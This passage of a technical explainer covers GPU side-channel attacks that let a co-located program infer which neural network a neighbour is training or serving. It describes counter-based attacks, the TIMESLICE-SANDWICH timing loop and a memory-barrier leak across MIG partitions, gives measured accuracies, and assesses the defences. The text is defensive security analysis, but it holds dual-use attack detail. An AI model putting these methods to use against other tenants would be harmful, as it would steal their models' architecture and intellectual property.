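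Their other proposal, much like Arefin and Serwadda's, is to let only administrators read the sensors. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA, the company replied that owners should turn these readings off for sensitive uses, including when a GPU is divided among customers.

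## What sharing a GPU reveals to other processes, 2020 to 2026

A background load can mask a neural network's emissions from a sensor outside the machine. Other customers' programs would be the cheapest such load, because those customers pay for their share of the GPU. But one of them may be an attacker, whose program can measure the activity of other programs on the same GPU without a sensor. What it can measure depends on how the owner divides the GPU.

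### Turns, shared processors and partitions

By default, programs sharing a GPU take turns, each using the whole chip during its time slice. A program that runs out of work early gives up the rest of its slice, so a neighbour can learn how busy it was by timing the wait for its own next turn. The neighbour can also look for changes the previous program left in the hardware. Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked other virtual machines on a shared GPU this way, through a small cache of recent address translations.

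The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing, share a GPU without taking turns. The programs become clients of one server, and according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, kernels from different clients may run on the same processor. The owner can cap a client's share of the GPU, but the cap doesn't reserve anything for the others. One client can therefore time its own small kernels or memory reads and notice when they slow down, much as Oracle's power-smoothing system does to check whether a GPU is idle.

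Since 2020, NVIDIA's server GPUs have also supported Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a GPU into up to seven fixed hardware partitions. Each partition has its own processors, part of the main cache and path to memory. A process in one partition can't compete with processes in another for these resources, only for whatever the partitions still share.

NVIDIA's current documentation makes different promises for each:

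| Way of sharing | What NVIDIA promises | What programs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time slices | An equal share of time for every process | The whole chip, in turn, with no protection from each other's faults |
| MPS | Separate address spaces | Caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware; one client's fatal fault stops the others on that GPU |
| MIG | Separate processors, cache and memory bandwidth; faults stay inside the partition | The connection to the rest of the computer, and the power supply |

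NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (Kubernetes is a system for running programs across many machines) warns that time slices provide no memory isolation. As Kubernetes' *Time-slicing* explains, this means that one program can use up memory that the others need. A program still can't simply read another's data, since NVIDIA also states that each program has its own address space.

Most of these promises cover faults, speed and access to data, not what a neighbour can infer from timing. For MIG, NVIDIA goes further and says that one client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients", which would rule out most timing attacks if it were strictly true. NVIDIA is more cautious about MPS, which the version of the guide on its Chinese site recommends only for cooperating processes that effectively act as a single application. An MPS server normally accepts clients from only one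 user, and the mode that accepts several users removes the isolation between them. MPS is therefore unsuitable for sharing a GPU with strangers.

### Leaky DNN and the performance counters

The early attacks on shared GPUs read the performance counters, which register the effects of other processes' work. UC Riverside's *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units* (2020) describes attacks from 2018 that recovered passwords and information about machine learning models. NVIDIA responded with a driver patch that let only privileged users read the counters.

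In 2020, Junyi Wei and colleagues got round the patch with an attack called Leaky DNN. Their attacker rented a virtual machine and installed an older driver that lacked the patch. A cloud provider therefore can't rely on a fix in software that the attacker installs. The attacker's program took turns on the GPU with a network that another virtual machine was training, and read the counters between the network's turns. It recovered hyperparameters of three networks, including VGG-16. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), such attacks can also reveal the types and order of the layers.

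### Timing a neighbour's turn

*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), by Hodong Kim and colleagues, describes an attack that needs neither counters nor special privileges. The attacker runs a kernel in which a single thread repeats an empty loop. The kernel does no useful arithmetic and hardly uses memory, so it competes with the other process for little except time on the GPU.

Kim and colleagues first had to find out how long a slice can last, which NVIDIA doesn't publish. They ran loops of increasing length beside another program on an RTX 3080. Loops of up to 2.0 milliseconds finished on time, but those of 2.1 milliseconds or more finished late because the GPU had interrupted them to run the other program. The limit was the same on the other two GPUs in the study.

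The attack uses a loop of 2.5 milliseconds. The GPU runs it for about 2.1 milliseconds, switches to the neighbour for one slice, then returns to finish the last 0.4. There is also an overhead of about 0.2 milliseconds, so the total time in milliseconds is roughly

$$t_{\text{measured}} \approx 2.5 + t_{\text{neighbour}} + 0.2$$

The attacker measures 3.2 milliseconds if the neighbour has only 0.5 milliseconds of work, and 4.8 milliseconds if the neighbour uses a full slice. By repeating the loop, the attacker gets a trace of the neighbour's slice lengths.

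The team recorded such traces while PyTorch trained 20 known image classifiers from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families. They then used a recurrent network to identify the model from a single pass through 4,000 training pictures. Its average F1 score, which combines how often its answers are right with how many cases of each model it finds, was 94.4% on the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090. The score was 94.8% when the victim trained on the same pictures as the attacker and 94.0% when the victim used pictures that the attacker had never used.

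This is a much coarser view than an emission gives. The attacker gets one reading every 3 to 5 milliseconds, while the three-dollar magnetic sensor of 2021 would take 140 to 235 readings in that time. A single slice can contain many layers, so the attack picks a model from a list and doesn't rebuild an unknown architecture. Kim and colleagues also tested it only on training, which repeats the same work for hours. A 6.6-millisecond query would fill about four slices and give the attacker at most four readings.

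### Background load against a neighbour

Kim and colleagues also ran one, two or three copies of an unrelated program on the RTX 4090 during the attack. Maia and colleagues used the same kind of measure to mask emissions. The table shows the F1 score, in per cent, by the number of copies running when the attacker practised and during the attack.

| Copies during practice | 1 during attack | 2 during attack | 3 during attack |
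|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0 | 75.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 69.5 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 87.8 |

Without any background load, the attacker scored 95.8% on this GPU. The score fell only to 85.87% on average when the attacker had practised with the right number of copies, and three copies protected the network no better than one. It fell further when the attacker had practised with the wrong number. Even the worst result, 50.16%, was about ten times what guessing among 20 models would achieve.

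An adaptive attacker could probably recover most of the lost accuracy by training on every number of copies. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attacker could instead check how many processes are running with nvidia-smi, a GPU status tool open to ordinary users, and choose the matching classifier. The number of copies stayed the same throughout each attack. A load that changed at random during a run might protect better, but the study doesn't test this.

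The background programs were probably quite light. Only 0.08% of readings exceeded 5.3 milliseconds, and the team discarded these as outliers. A neighbour's full slice already brings the reading to 4.8 milliseconds, so the programs together can rarely have added more than another half a millisecond. A heavy load might have disrupted the attack more, but only if it was irregular. A program that always took a full slice would add the same delay to every reading, and the attacker could subtract it.

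The owner might do better to run the filler in the same process as the network, in a second stream, so that the two share a time slice. If the filler always had work waiting, the slice would last the full 2.1 milliseconds, and the attacker would measure about 4.8 milliseconds every time, whatever the network was doing. Two MPS clients would also share a slice, but Kubernetes doesn't allow MPS and time-slicing on the same GPU. Nobody appears to have tested this defence. It would take time from every other program on the GPU, because the network would never give up its slice early, and it wouldn't stop attacks through caches or address translations.

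### Changing the schedule

Kim and colleagues propose several remedies and test none of them.

The simplest defence is to restrict the CUDA function that times the loop, or to make its clock less precise. Either change would inconvenience developers who use the function to time their own programs. An attacker could also look for another clock, which would not need to be very precise because the differences that matter are tenths of a millisecond.

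A cloud provider could instead look for the attacker and turn on stronger protection only when it finds one. Existing detectors watch for unusual cache misses and similar events, but an empty loop causes few of these. A new detector would have to recognise a program that repeatedly launches short, fixed-length kernels. False alarms are likely because Oracle's smoothing system does something similar for a legitimate reason.

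Changing the maximum length of a slice would disrupt the attack more directly. If the limit rose to 4 milliseconds, the 2.5-millisecond loop would finish without interruption and reveal nothing. If it fell to 1 millisecond, the GPU would interrupt the loop twice and the reading would mix two of the neighbour's slices. NVIDIA's software for cars already offers three limits, depending on a program's priority, and Kim and colleagues suggest that a detector could switch between them. Kubernetes has a similar setting for ordinary GPUs, with short, medium and long slices, but it is experimental and off by default.

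The limit would have to change often and unpredictably, because an attacker could find a new one in a second or two. Kim and colleagues needed 550 loops of about 2 milliseconds each to find it. The attacker would also need practice recordings for each setting, but three settings would only triple that work. Shorter slices waste more time on switching. If the 0.2 milliseconds of overhead is mostly switching time, it takes up about 9% of the time with 2.1-millisecond slices and 17% with 1-millisecond slices. Longer slices make every other program wait longer for its turn.

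Another proposal is to give every program slices of exactly the same length, leaving no differences to measure. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't support Kim and colleagues' belief that the company's Kubernetes software can already do this by giving each program the same number of "replicas", or shares of the GPU. A program that requests two replicas gets no more time than one that requests one, and nothing suggests that a program keeps the GPU after it runs out of work. To protect the network, the GPU would have to sit idle until the slice ended. A network with 0.5 milliseconds of work in a 2.1-millisecond slice would leave the GPU idle for 76% of the slice.

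Their last proposal is to put the attacker and the network in separate MIG partitions, which don't take turns on the GPU. NVIDIA recommended the same when the team reported the attack, along with Confidential Compute, its system for encrypted and isolated computing on a GPU. The company said that this kind of leak would be difficult to remove entirely without a significant loss of performance. A provider can still use time slices within a partition, so the network's owner has to make sure that nobody else can run programs in the same one.

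### A leak between partitions

MIG stops the time-slice attack in principle, but *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to observe a neighbouring partition on NVIDIA's H100 and H200. It relies on memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. The GPU issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, and they affect every partition. While one partition is launching kernels, a certain memory-read instruction takes about 0.7% longer in the others.

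That small delay was enough to identify which of 20 language models was answering a prompt, with an F1 score of 94.28%. Unlike *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, this attack works during inference. It took a reading every 0.2 milliseconds, which is still too slow to separate individual kernels. GPT-Neo, one of the models, launched about 19,000 kernels in a run of less than three seconds, or more than one per reading. The trace therefore shows how densely a model launches kernels, which differs enough between models to tell them apart.

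The leak depends on the generation of GPU. On the older A30 and A100, launching a kernel doesn't trigger barriers that reach other partitions, so the attack fails. But earlier researchers used a different weakness in those GPUs to identify networks during loading. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions better and weaken the signal.

They suggest two untested software defences. The network's owner could rent a second partition and issue barriers from it at random times. Issuing them inside the network's own partition would slow the network considerably. Or the owner could merge the network into a few long kernels. That would remove most of the launches, and also the gaps that a magnetic sensor picks up, but it takes a lot of engineering and is harder for networks that rely on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

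Kernel launches by other programs make the signal noisier but don't hide it. Gu and colleagues measured how fast one partition could deliberately send data to another through the barriers, and the rate fell from 1.57 kilobits per second on a quiet GPU to 0.77 when two other programs each launched 3,000 kernels a second. The choice of filler therefore affects how much noise is added. Meta's power-smoothing kernel would add almost no barriers because it starts once and keeps running, while dummy inferences launch as many kernels as real ones.

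### What to run beside a protected network

Running a background load under MPS probably masks the network better than running it in a separate MIG partition, but it would also reveal more to an untrusted neighbour. Part of the masking probably comes from contention between the load and the network, which MPS allows and MIG prevents. A load in a separate partition still adds to the current in the power cable, but the network's layers would keep their usual durations.

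| What runs beside the network | Sensor on the power cable | Radio receiver | Another customer's program on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, on a GPU of its own | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| The owner's other work under MPS, on the same GPU | Possibly stopped, but untested against an adaptive attacker | Untested; the work would need to use memory heavily | Stopped |
| Other customers' programs, in time slices | Untested | Untested | Not stopped |
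| Other customers' programs, in MIG partitions | Untested | Untested | Partly stopped; the H100 and H200 leak kernel launches |

An owner who needs protection from both kinds of observer should reserve the whole GPU and run only trusted work beside the network. For example, a company with several networks could serve two of them from one GPU under MPS, or run a training job in the background, and add dummy inferences only when there is too little real work. The owner should also stop ordinary users from reading the GPU's power sensors.

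If a whole GPU is too expensive for a small network, MIG is the best remaining choice, preferably on a GPU generation without the barrier leak. The owner should still assume that someone with a sensor or a receiver can read the network's trace.
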